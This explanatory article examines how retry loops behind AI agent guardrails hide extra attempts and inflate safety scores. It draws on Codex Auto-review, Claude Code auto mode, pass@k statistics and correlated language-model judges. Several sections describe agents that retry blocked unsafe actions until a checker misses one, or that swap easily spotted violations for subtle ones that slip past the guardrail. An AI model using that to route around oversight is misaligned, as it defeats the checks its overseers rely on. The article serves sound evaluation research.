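# Hidden extra attempts in tests of AI agent safety measures

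## What is a hidden extra attempt?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. Some of these actions can do damage, so developers often place a *checker* between the model and its tools to accept or reject actions before they run. The checker may be a fixed list of forbidden commands, a second language model or a person. A *guardrail* is a checker whose purpose is safety or compliance with rules.

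After a rejection, the task is still unfinished, so many systems let the agent propose something else, usually up to a fixed limit. This is a *retry loop*, and each new proposal is an extra attempt.

Extra attempts make it harder to measure how much a guardrail helps. Suppose a research team runs the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with a guardrail and a retry loop and once with neither. The guarded agent chooses again after every rejection, while the unguarded agent's first choice at each step is always carried out. If the guarded agent completes more tasks without breaking the rules, the improvement may come from the guardrail's check, the extra attempts or the advice in the rejection messages, and these effects can't be separated using a single score. The extra attempts are *hidden* when the comparison agent gets nothing equivalent and the published counts of steps or tool calls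 leave them out.

### Proposing, checking, executing

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven run mainly on one simple cycle. The surrounding program sends the model the task and the history so far. The model writes its reasoning and requests a tool call. The program then runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

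A checker interrupts this cycle to review what the model has written before the program runs it. At that point the model's output is a *proposal*, meaning an action or answer that nobody has yet executed or accepted. If the checker accepts the proposal, the program runs it as before. If the checker rejects it, nothing outside the conversation has changed, and the agent can choose again. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong directory has to carry on without it, but if the checker blocks the deletion, the directory is still there when the agent makes its next choice.

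The second choice can differ from the first even if the agent learns nothing in between, because language models usually produce text by random sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. One different token early on can lead to a different command. For example, an agent that has to free some disk space might propose wiping a shared cache directory seven times out of ten and propose listing the largest files first the other three times. A checker that blocks the wipe and simply asks again will eventually get the listing, because it filters the agent's proposals without changing the agent's tendencies.

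With sampling switched off, the program always takes the most probable token, so retrying the same prompt no longer produces a different proposal. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found this while preparing an experiment on small code-writing models. Without random sampling, the model returned a byte-identical program on every retry, so Verma ran all retries at a temperature of 0.8. A rejection message, however, alters the prompt and can change the next proposal even without random sampling. A changed proposal after a denial is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the denial.

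An agent can also make several attempts at a whole solution. Agentless, one of the systems in Rombaut's sample, by default generates 20 candidate patches for a software bug independently and picks one by majority vote. Six of the other agents instead refine a single attempt using the errors they encounter. Rombaut points out that benchmark scores conflate the quality of one attempt with the strategy for making several, so an agent that samples 40 mediocre patches and keeps the best may outscore one that writes better patches. A retry loop behind a guardrail creates the same problem for individual actions, where it is easier to overlook because the loop looks like part of the safety measure.

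### What can follow a rejection

Systems differ a good deal in what they do next, and the differences decide what an experiment can measure.

- The run can stop. Inspect, the framework for testing models that UK AISI's *Tool Approval* documents (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute), lets a checker return a "terminate" decision, which ends the test item on the spot. The agent gets no extra attempt.
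- The system can draw a new proposal from the original prompt, with no sign that an earlier one failed. This is *blind resampling*. A retry of this kind, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, "has learned nothing about the failure".
- The agent can receive a *bare denial*, which tells it that its proposal failed but not why. This still carries some information. The agent can usually see its rejected proposal in the history, and may steer away from it or stay close to it.
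- The agent can receive *corrective feedback*, a message about what was wrong or what to do instead. In Verma's experiment this was the input on which the program failed, the value the test expected and the value the program returned.
- A person can decide. Inspect's "escalate" decision passes the proposal to the next approver in a chain, who may be human. Whatever that person knows about the task then becomes part of the result.
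- The system can give in. One plugin for coding agents, listed as SkillsMP's *reviewer-max-tries*, has a setting for how often its check will block "before letting the agent through". A run that ends this way has used up its retries and still finished with work that the checker never accepted. If a study reports it simply as a run "with the guardrail on", the reader cannot know this.

Real products chain several of these, for instance corrective feedback for the first few denials and then a human decision.

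For a test of corrective feedback to mean much, the feedback must also be limited to information the system would have in real use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of an evaluator who shows the retrying agent diagnostics from a hidden reference test, although the agent in production would see only the public tests. The experiment then measures how well the agent does with help it would not get in production. Hidden tests can still determine the final score, but the agent should not see their diagnostics unless the deployed system has an equivalent. The same would apply to a guardrail experiment in which the rejection message draws on the benchmark's list of forbidden outcomes.

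### Why rejected proposals go uncounted

Extra attempts are mostly hidden by accident. A "step" or "tool call" in an agent's log normally means an action that ran, so a rejected proposal isn't counted as one.

When researchers use Inspect to test an agent that runs its own tool loop, Inspect checks each model response before the agent program receives it. If a response is rejected, Inspect tells the model, has it generate another and passes only the replacement to the agent program. The agent's own history therefore contains no trace of the rejected call. Inspect also records no tool events for these agents, because it does not execute their calls, but its transcript does show the approval decisions. Researchers can find the retries by counting rejections among those decisions, but not by counting tool events. Three rejected responses in a row end the test item, so an agent program can receive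 the model's third proposal with no sign that the first two were rejected.

SWE-agent, a widely used research agent for fixing software bugs, handles blocked commands inside a single step. According to a code outline in a DEV Community walkthrough, an inner loop queries the model up to three times by default. If a command matches a blocklist, the loop adds a message about the block and queries the model again. The outer function then records one output, however many queries the loop made.

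Retries also occur in places that have nothing to do with safety. The documentation for Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, distinguishes eight kinds of retry. Only three of them send the model a new request that reflects the failure, and the other five are not visible to the model. The retries happen at different layers, each with its own limit. A retry at one layer can repeat all the attempts of the layer below it, so a stated maximum of three retries may allow considerably more than three.

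A comparison can look fair even though the guarded agent gets extra attempts. If a study gives both agents 30 steps and counts only executed actions, the unguarded agent gets 30 proposals, while the guarded agent gets 30 plus however many the checker rejects. The difference would show up in token counts or money spent if the study includes rejected proposals in those totals.

### Two loops in everyday use

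Commercial coding agents now commonly have retry loops of this sort. OpenAI added one to its agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it may read and edit certain files and run local commands. It has to ask permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as reach the network. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

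*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative snapshot of agent actions inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The ratios depend on the use and the configuration, but the snapshot fits the team's more general statement that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

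A denial in this system gives the agent corrective feedback. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to continue only with a materially safer alternative, or else to stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, interrupt the turn. A user can also approve one retry of a specific denied action, which the reviewer then judges again, taking that approval into account.

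Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had a similar feature since March 2026, when Anthropic announced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A classifier, itself a language model, judges actions that fall outside a set of routine safe ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent receives a denial as the result of its tool call, along with an instruction to look for a safer path and respect the boundary. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same limits.

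Some details have since changed in ways that matter for testing. In the engineering post, the process terminates at the limit if no user is present. In its current documentation, Anthropic describes a different rule for unattended runs with no channel for approval, under which the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. Automated benchmarks are generally unattended, so a limit that restrains retries in ordinary use may not restrain them in a benchmark. According to the same documentation, the reason given for a denial in most sessions is now only the name of the rule the action matched, such as data exfiltration, with no written explanation. The agent therefore learns more than it would from a bare denial but less than it would from corrective feedback.

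Seven in 10,000 actions are denied, but denials are more common when counted by session. Anthropic says that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial. Benchmarks score whole tasks, so the share of tasks with a retry matters more than the share of actions. Benchmarks built to provoke dangerous actions should also produce many more denials than office work does.

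The error rates that both companies publish, however, mostly describe single decisions. A *miss* is an unsafe proposal that the checker accepts, and a *false alarm* is a safe one that it rejects. Anthropic measured miss rates of 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and a false alarm rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic. In a later test with a planted dangerous command, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands and paid human testers caught 13.6% of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping. Another of their figures, 96.1% on a test called MonitoringBench, covers whole runs, but it measures whether the reviewer would reject any action in the run.

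None of these numbers covers what the agent proposes after a denial. If the agent tries another version of the same risky action, the checker has another chance to miss it, so a 17% miss rate per action does not mean a 17% miss rate per task.

### What a better score can mean

When a guarded agent causes less harm than an unguarded one, a reader may draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the whole system does less harm, that the agent proposes less harm, or that the feedback corrects the agent.

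Retries don't undermine the claim about the whole system, because they are part of what the user gets. Anthropic sensibly built its loop partly so that a false alarm would lead to "a single retry" rather than the loss of a whole session, and a customer has little reason to care which component produced the benefit. The right test of this claim is to compare complete products, as Trajectory Labs did for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to hijack the agent. In that evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned and published, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, but the results are decent evidence that, in the versions tested, the system with the reviewer was safer against these attacks.

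The same figures do not measure whether the model proposed fewer harmful actions. A checker removes harmful proposals before they run, so the executed actions would look safer even if the agent's behaviour had not changed. In the disk-space example, the agent still proposes the wipe in seven draws out of ten, but the record of executed actions shows a careful agent that lists files first. To support a claim about the agent, a study has to count every proposal, including rejected ones. It also has to separate first proposals from retries, because an agent that keeps retrying one bad idea can produce many rejected proposals.

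The claim that feedback corrects the agent is the hardest to establish. Four safer continuations after seven denials may all be corrections, but some of those agents might have taken the safer route on a second attempt with no rationale, or after a bare "no". Finding out requires a comparison in which other agents get the same number of attempts without the advice. Verma shows that this comparison can reverse a result in ordinary programming tasks. For the smallest model in the main experiment, feedback on failed programs seemed clearly better than a single attempt, but it did worse than letting the agent try again without feedback.

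## How far can extra attempts move a score by themselves?

Verma's comparison could reverse because a second attempt helps even without advice. The calculation below uses illustrative numbers, not measured ones, to show how much it can help on a single risky step.

### One risky step

Suppose an agent has reached a step where it might do something unsafe. A share u of its proposals for this step is unsafe. The checker catches a share r of the unsafe proposals and wrongly rejects a share f of the safe ones, so its miss rate is 1 − r and its false alarm rate is f. A proposal is safe and accepted with probability (1 − u)(1 − f), and unsafe and accepted with probability u(1 − r). Together these give the chance A that the checker accepts a proposal:

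A = (1 − u)(1 − f) + u(1 − r)

If a rejection ends the run, that is the whole story. Now let the agent make up to K proposals, each a fresh draw with the same u (blind resampling). The agent reaches its second proposal with probability 1 − A, its third with probability (1 − A)², and so on. Adding these up gives a multiplier:

M = 1 + (1 − A) + … + (1 − A)^(K−1) = (1 − (1 − A)^K) / A

The step ends safely with probability (1 − u)(1 − f)M and unsafely with probability u(1 − r)M. The agent runs out of proposals and stops with probability (1 − A)^K. M is also the average number of proposals the agent makes at the step, so a team that logs every proposal can measure it directly.

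If u = 0.20, r = 0.80 and f = 0.05, then A = 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80, and with three proposals M = 0.992 / 0.80 = 1.24.

| Arrangement | Safe | Unsafe | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Check, stop at first rejection | 76.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Check, up to three blind proposals | 94.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Check, up to three proposals, feedback cuts u to 0.05 on retries | 95.6% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

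The last row assumes very good advice. The first proposal is as risky as before, because no feedback has arrived yet, but every retry is only a quarter as likely to be unsafe. Even so, the advice adds little. The full system's safe completion rate is 19.6 points higher than when the agent stops at the first rejection, and blind retrying alone accounts for 18.2 of those points. Blind retrying already leads to safe completion of most rejected steps, so the advice has few left to improve. Anyone who compared only the full system with stopping at the first rejection, and credited the whole gain to feedback, would overstate the effect of the feedback about fourteen times.

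The reduction in harm, by contrast, comes from the check, which cuts the unsafe share from 20% to 4.0%. Blind retrying then raises it to 5.0%, because each new proposal gives the checker another chance to miss something, and adding feedback brings it back down to 4.2%. A researcher who cares mainly about harm therefore has more reason to value the feedback than one who looks at completed tasks.

Blind retrying also doesn't lower the share of accepted actions that are unsafe. M multiplies safe and unsafe outcomes equally, so one accepted action in 20 is unsafe whether the agent gets one proposal or a hundred.

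The effect depends heavily on how risky the step is. With u = 0.02 and the same checker, three blind proposals raise safe completion from 93.1% to 99.5%, mostly by undoing false alarms. With u = 0.50, they raise safe completion from 47.5% to 76.3%, but also raise unsafe outcomes from 10.0% to 16.1%. Retries can therefore distort scores most on benchmarks built to provoke dangerous actions.

### Extra draws need something that selects among them

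Now replace the checker with one that ignores the proposal and rejects 20% of everything at random. The rejection rate is the same as before, and so is the average number of proposals. After up to three proposals the result is 79.4% safe, 19.8% unsafe and 0.8% stopped, almost exactly what the agent achieves with no checker. The extra draws bring no benefit because nothing favours the safe ones. (Random rejections can for this reason serve as a comparison arm in an experiment.)

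The unsafe share among accepted proposals is u(1 − r)/A, which is smaller than u only when r is larger than f. This means the miss rate (1 − r) and the false alarm rate (f) must add up to less than one. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems, and it gives the same condition for its method to keep its advantage when the verifier makes errors.

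The gain from extra attempts depends heavily on how one of them is selected. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a model called Codex-S on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the team used unit tests to pick a program that worked, and 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability. The model and the number of samples were the same in both cases, so the 33-point gap comes entirely from the selection method.

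The score also depends on what happens at the retry limit. Some loops, like the coding plugin mentioned earlier, run the final proposal even though the checker rejected it. In the example, only 0.8% of steps reach that point, but 80% of the proposals this checker rejects are unsafe, so running the final one raises unsafe outcomes from 5.0% to about 5.6%. If the limit is two proposals instead of three, the same policy produces 8.0% unsafe outcomes, twice the figure for stopping at the first rejection, with a completion rate of 100%.

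### Measuring the value of attempts with pass@k

Code researchers have a standard measure for the value of repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the one-step model with a perfect checker. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of taking the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that knows the unit tests. With r = 1 and f = 0, the chance of a safe outcome is 1 − u^K, or 99.2% in the example. For independent attempts, this is the highest score a retry loop can reach. The fairly good checker in the table reaches 94.2%.

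The true p is unknown, so someone has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is to run the task n times, count c successes and put c/n into the formula. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. For k above one it comes out too low on average, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, and an estimate of p that is too low loses more than an equally large error in the other direction gains. Their unbiased estimator counts subsets instead:

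pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no success. Suppose three of ten runs succeed and k is three. Of the 120 possible groups of three runs, 35 contain only failures, so the estimate is 70.8%. The plug-in formula gives 65.7%, though the two would nearly agree with 100 runs.

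The number of runs also determines how noisy the estimate is. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case sampling error and concludes that two to four times k samples per problem are enough for a stable figure across a benchmark. For a loop of three proposals (k = 3), that would mean six to twelve runs of every task.

Extra attempts can hide a real difference between agents as well as create a false one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares a Qwen model before and after reinforcement training on about 500 simulated business tasks. With one attempt per task, the trained model led in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two were almost indistinguishable. The training had mostly made the model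 more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and allowing many attempts hides that improvement.

### Why an average success rate misleads

Pass@k should be estimated for each task and then averaged, as Milletarì and Kundu also set out. Putting the single average success rate that benchmarks usually report into the formula overstates the gain from extra attempts whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the average is 50%. If every task has a success chance of 0.5, three attempts give 87.5% and ten give 99.9%. But if half the tasks succeed with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, three attempts solve 99.9% of the easy tasks and 27.1% of the hard ones, for an average of 63.5%. Ten attempts raise that average to 82.6%.

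Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern at a much larger scale. They reanalysed repeated attempts by language models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on any one problem or prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate generally fell far more slowly, because a small fraction of problems and prompts had extremely low success rates. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no such prompts to slow the fall in its average failure rate.

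Each rejection also makes it more likely that the task is a hard one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) fits a simple accept-or-reject model to one language model's results on a coding benchmark. About 58% of the tasks were easy, with a success chance of 0.87 per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a chance of 0.13. The unit tests accepted every correct program and rejected three quarters of the wrong ones. Given these values, a task has an 83% chance of being hard after one rejection and a 97% chance after two. The third attempt therefore goes almost entirely to tasks where the language model is weak, and an estimate that assumes an average chance of success will be much too high.

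The same thing can happen to the guardrail in the one-step example. The 20% of unsafe proposals could be spread evenly, so that every situation carries a one-in-five risk. Or the agent could be perfectly safe in four situations out of five and always unsafe in the fifth. Check-and-stop can't tell these agents apart: both come out at 76% safe, 4% unsafe and 20% stopped. Allow three blind proposals and they separate. The first agent reaches the 94.2% in the table. The second reaches 80.0% safe, no better than with no checker at all, and its unsafe outcomes more than double to 9.8%, because it makes the same dangerous proposal again and again until the checker misses it. (That figure assumes the checker judges each repeat afresh. A checker that always makes the same mistake would behave differently.)

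A real loop of this kind gave results close to the second pattern. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a computer-using agent on 45 desktop tasks in which an easy shortcut would damage something the user had not asked it to touch. The guardrail sent feedback with each rejection, allowed up to three proposals in each state, and ended the run if it approved none of them. Without the guardrail, 62.2% of the tasks ended safely and 37.8% unsafely. With it, 62.2% still ended safely, 33.3% ended unsafely and 4.4% were stopped. One task went from unsafe to safe, one from unsafe to stopped, and one from safe to stopped.

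Retries may have little effect because the guardrail rarely objects or because the agent keeps returning to the same shortcut. This guardrail correctly classified only half of a sample of actions from such tasks. The outcomes alone can't separate the two explanations, and chance could account for changes in three tasks out of 45. Still, they are a reason not to treat the one-step table as a forecast, since a retry loop can add 18 points or none, and we can't tell which from single-attempt scores.

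### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas assume that the attempts are independent draws from the same distribution. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes implementations that break this assumption by using the number of unit tests in place of the number of attempts. For example, if one agent's single submission passes four of ten tests and another's passes two of five, both have a 40% pass rate, but the misused formula gives them pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%. In a benchmark of simulated agents, the same error produced scores of about 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct calculation gave scores between 0 and about 0.12.

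Proposals inside a retry loop are not independent either, except under blind resampling. The real gain will be smaller than the formula predicts if an agent that can see its rejected proposal tends to repeat it with small changes, and may be larger if the agent deliberately tries something different. If the model gives the same proposal every time, as Verma's did when sampling was off, retries add nothing. But *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) included a baseline that retried commercial models up to five times at a temperature of zero, reasoning that their outputs still vary from call to call.

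This makes it risky to calculate the value of retries from a single-attempt score. A team can measure pass@k properly by running each task several times from the beginning and resetting the environment between runs, but this only gives the value of fresh whole attempts. Halfway through a run, the files have already changed and the agent has a history behind it, so a team can only measure the value of a second proposal at that point by running an experiment with the loop itself.

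### False alarms and long tasks

An agent also gets an extra attempt when the checker rejects a safe action. If every proposal is safe and the checker's false alarm rate is f, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is 1 − (1 − f)^T. At a 5% false alarm rate, that chance is 40% for 10 steps and 64% for 20. Even at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic, a run with 100 checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

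Some guardrails raise far more false alarms than that. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured false alarm rates from 2.68% to 26.76% for two model-based guardrails working from text alone. Both raised more false alarms when they checked the agent's detailed plan than when they checked at the earlier perception stage, perhaps because a list of concrete actions looks more dangerous out of context. False alarms kept the agent from completing some safe tasks. It finished 61.87% of the safe tasks with no guardrail, 59.20% with the guardrail that had the lowest false alarm rate, and 45.15% with the one that had the highest.

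Readers have to check whether a published rate is per action or per run. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false alarm if the guardrail intervenes at any step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitors fired on 29.3% of harmless runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. If those runs had five checked steps each, a rate of only 6.7% per step would produce that figure.

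Retry loops hide false alarms from the final score. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a set of guardrails that returned corrective feedback, allowed two retries and then blocked the call and alerted a human. They report a false positive rate of 0.5%, because only two of the 429 scenarios that the agent had passed without guardrails ended up wrongly blocked. But a scenario still counts as a pass if the guardrail rejects a good call and then accepts the next one. If each scenario had one checked call and errors were independent, a guardrail that wrongly rejected 17% of good calls would reject three in a row about 0.5% of the time. The true rate per call may be much lower, but the published figure doesn't rule out 17%.

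Extra attempts affect comparisons with a check-and-stop baseline. On a harmless ten-step task with a 5% false alarm rate, only 60% of runs finish if the first rejection ends the run, while 99.9% finish if the agent can make up to three proposals per step. The loop appears to add 40 points, but the whole gain comes from recovering runs that false alarms would have stopped.

Risky steps compound in the same way. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the risk and the checker of the original example, and a run succeeds only if all ten end safely. With no checker, 10.7% of runs succeed, and with check-and-stop, 6.4% do. Allowing three blind proposals per step raises this to 55.3%, and adding good feedback raises it to 64.0%. Retrying alone therefore accounts for 49 of the 58 percentage points that retrying with feedback gains over check-and-stop. Few real tasks consist of ten equally dangerous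 steps, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but they show its direction. The advice in the feedback supplies 7% of the gain on one step and 15% on ten. A successful run in the blind loop uses about 12 proposals, but a log of executed actions shows only ten.

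## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

A retry loop ends as soon as the checker accepts a proposal, even if the proposal is bad. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a false alarm, since the agent can propose again after the checker rejects a good proposal, but not for a miss, since nobody looks at that step again.

### A ceiling that retries cannot raise

Suppose an agent's answer is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability e. On each attempt, the agent produces a correct answer that passes with probability p and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)e. Otherwise it tries again with the same odds. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

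p / (p + (1 − p)e)

however many attempts the agent may make. With e = 0.1, this is 81% for an agent with p = 0.3 and 34% for an agent with p = 0.05.

More attempts only bring the agent closer to this ceiling. With p = 0.05, a single attempt ends in a correct accepted answer 5% of the time and in a wrong one 9.5% of the time. With up to ten attempts, these rates rise to 27% and 52%. A benchmark that counts every accepted answer as a success would show a rise from 14.5% to 79%, although about two thirds of those "successes" are wrong. Raising the ceiling to 90% would require cutting the checker's miss rate from 10% to about 0.6%.

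Real checkers also reject some correct answers, which lowers the ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives this lower ceiling as a/s, where a is the chance that an answer is correct and passes, and s is the chance that an answer passes, whether or not it is correct.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling in 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Both come with a few unit tests, and other researchers had written much more thorough tests for the same problems. The team used the original tests as the checker and the thorough ones to determine which programs were actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that were correct was lower for weaker models. In many cases a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt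 by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because its passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first tries. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The team also scored the results, giving one point for a correct program and subtracting up to eight for a wrong one that passed the checker. Extra attempts carried no penalty. When a wrong program lost four points, all four models in this comparison did best with five attempts or fewer. The team's fitted mixture of easy and hard tasks, described in the previous section, helps to explain why. In 100 tasks, the second attempt adds 8.5 correct programs and 6.1 wrong ones. The third adds only 2.8 correct programs and 3.9 wrong ones, because most of the tasks still open by then are hard. If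 a wrong program loses as much as a correct one gains, stopping after two attempts gives the best score. The models are old, but the same calculation applies to any agent whose rejected tasks are mostly hard ones.

### Better agents make errors that are harder to catch

The miss rate e also depends on which model's work is being checked. Iyengar reanalysed public data from 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, this rate had a strong positive correlation with the model's ability.

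Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they found more false passes among weaker models. Both results can be true because Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 5% of the strong model's. The weak model's share is higher because it writes so many wrong programs, even though the tests catch nearly all of them.

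Language models used as checkers have the same difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other errors that were easy to spot. Strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

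Part of this depends on how the pass mark is set. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model under 19 reward models, which score each answer instead of passing or failing it. At a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine. This adjustment isn't possible with a fixed set of unit tests, which has no pass mark to change.

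These experiments tested wrong answers, and the results may differ for unsafe actions. A stronger agent may also propose fewer unsafe actions, which raises the ceiling even if the checker misses more of them. Still, a guardrail's miss rate on an older agent is poor evidence of its miss rate on a newer one, and Iyengar recommends measuring it again whenever the agent changes.

### Judges that share blind spots

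A majority vote among several judges can catch more wrong answers, but it helps less when the judges are language models, because they tend to miss the same ones. If three judges each missed 20% of wrong answers and their errors were independent, a majority vote would miss only 10.4%.

Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, each judged by eight language models. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Iyengar proves that, on a given task, extra votes lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 tasks, although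 the average ceiling hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points. Extra judges sometimes help a lot, but a team has to test them on known errors to learn whether they do.

A standard formula expresses the overlap as a number of independent judges. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

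k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. (Kohli defined "right" as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.) Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in their main panel, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5. The overlap was greater among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

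*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge can mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. This is a concern for guardrails that run on the same model as the agent. Using a different type of model may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

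A well-chosen second judge can still remove most of the misses. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes olympiad mathematics proofs and checks them with versions of one model. In an audit of 300 proofs, a version trained on worked examples wrongly accepted eight. A version with further reinforcement training rejected six of those eight, so requiring both to approve cut the rate of false acceptances from 4.5% to 1.1%. Another version would have rejected only two as the second judge. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a second judge helps when it misses different errors from the first, and that this can happen even when both are versions of the same model.

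### What gets past a guardrail

A single guardrail also has blind spots. A command that deletes a whole disk is easy to recognise as dangerous, while a routine-looking configuration change that exposes private data is not. The example in the previous section gave every unsafe proposal the same chance of passing. Now suppose that 15% of the agent's proposals are obviously unsafe, and the checker catches 95% of these. Another 5% are unsafe in ways that are hard to see, and the checker catches only 10% of these. The other 80% are safe, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of them.

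| Arrangement | Safe | Unsafe, easy to see | Unsafe, hard to see | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 80.00% | 15.00% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Check, stop at first rejection | 76.00% | 0.75% | 4.50% | 18.75% |
| Check, unlimited blind retries | 93.54% | 0.92% | 5.54% | 0% |

Unsafe executions rise from 5.3% with check-and-stop to 6.5% with unlimited retries. Hard-to-see violations make up a quarter of the unsafe proposals but 86% of the unsafe executions, with or without retries. With unlimited retries, they are more common than with no guardrail at all (5.5% against 5.0%). This happens because the guardrail rejects many easy-to-see violations, the agent tries again, and some of the new proposals contain hard-to-see violations, which the guardrail rarely catches.

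Good feedback does little to reduce unsafe executions, because nearly all the unsafe proposals that get rejected are the easy-to-see kind. If the agent never makes an easy-to-see mistake after its first rejection, and its safe and hard-to-see proposals keep their relative proportions, unsafe executions fall only from 6.5% to 6.3%. If it instead replaces half of those easy-to-see mistakes with hard-to-see ones, perhaps by looking for another route to the same forbidden result, unsafe executions rise to 7.5%. The guardrail would reject fewer retries in both cases, so a study would need to sort violations by kind to tell the two cases apart.

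### Choosing the highest score

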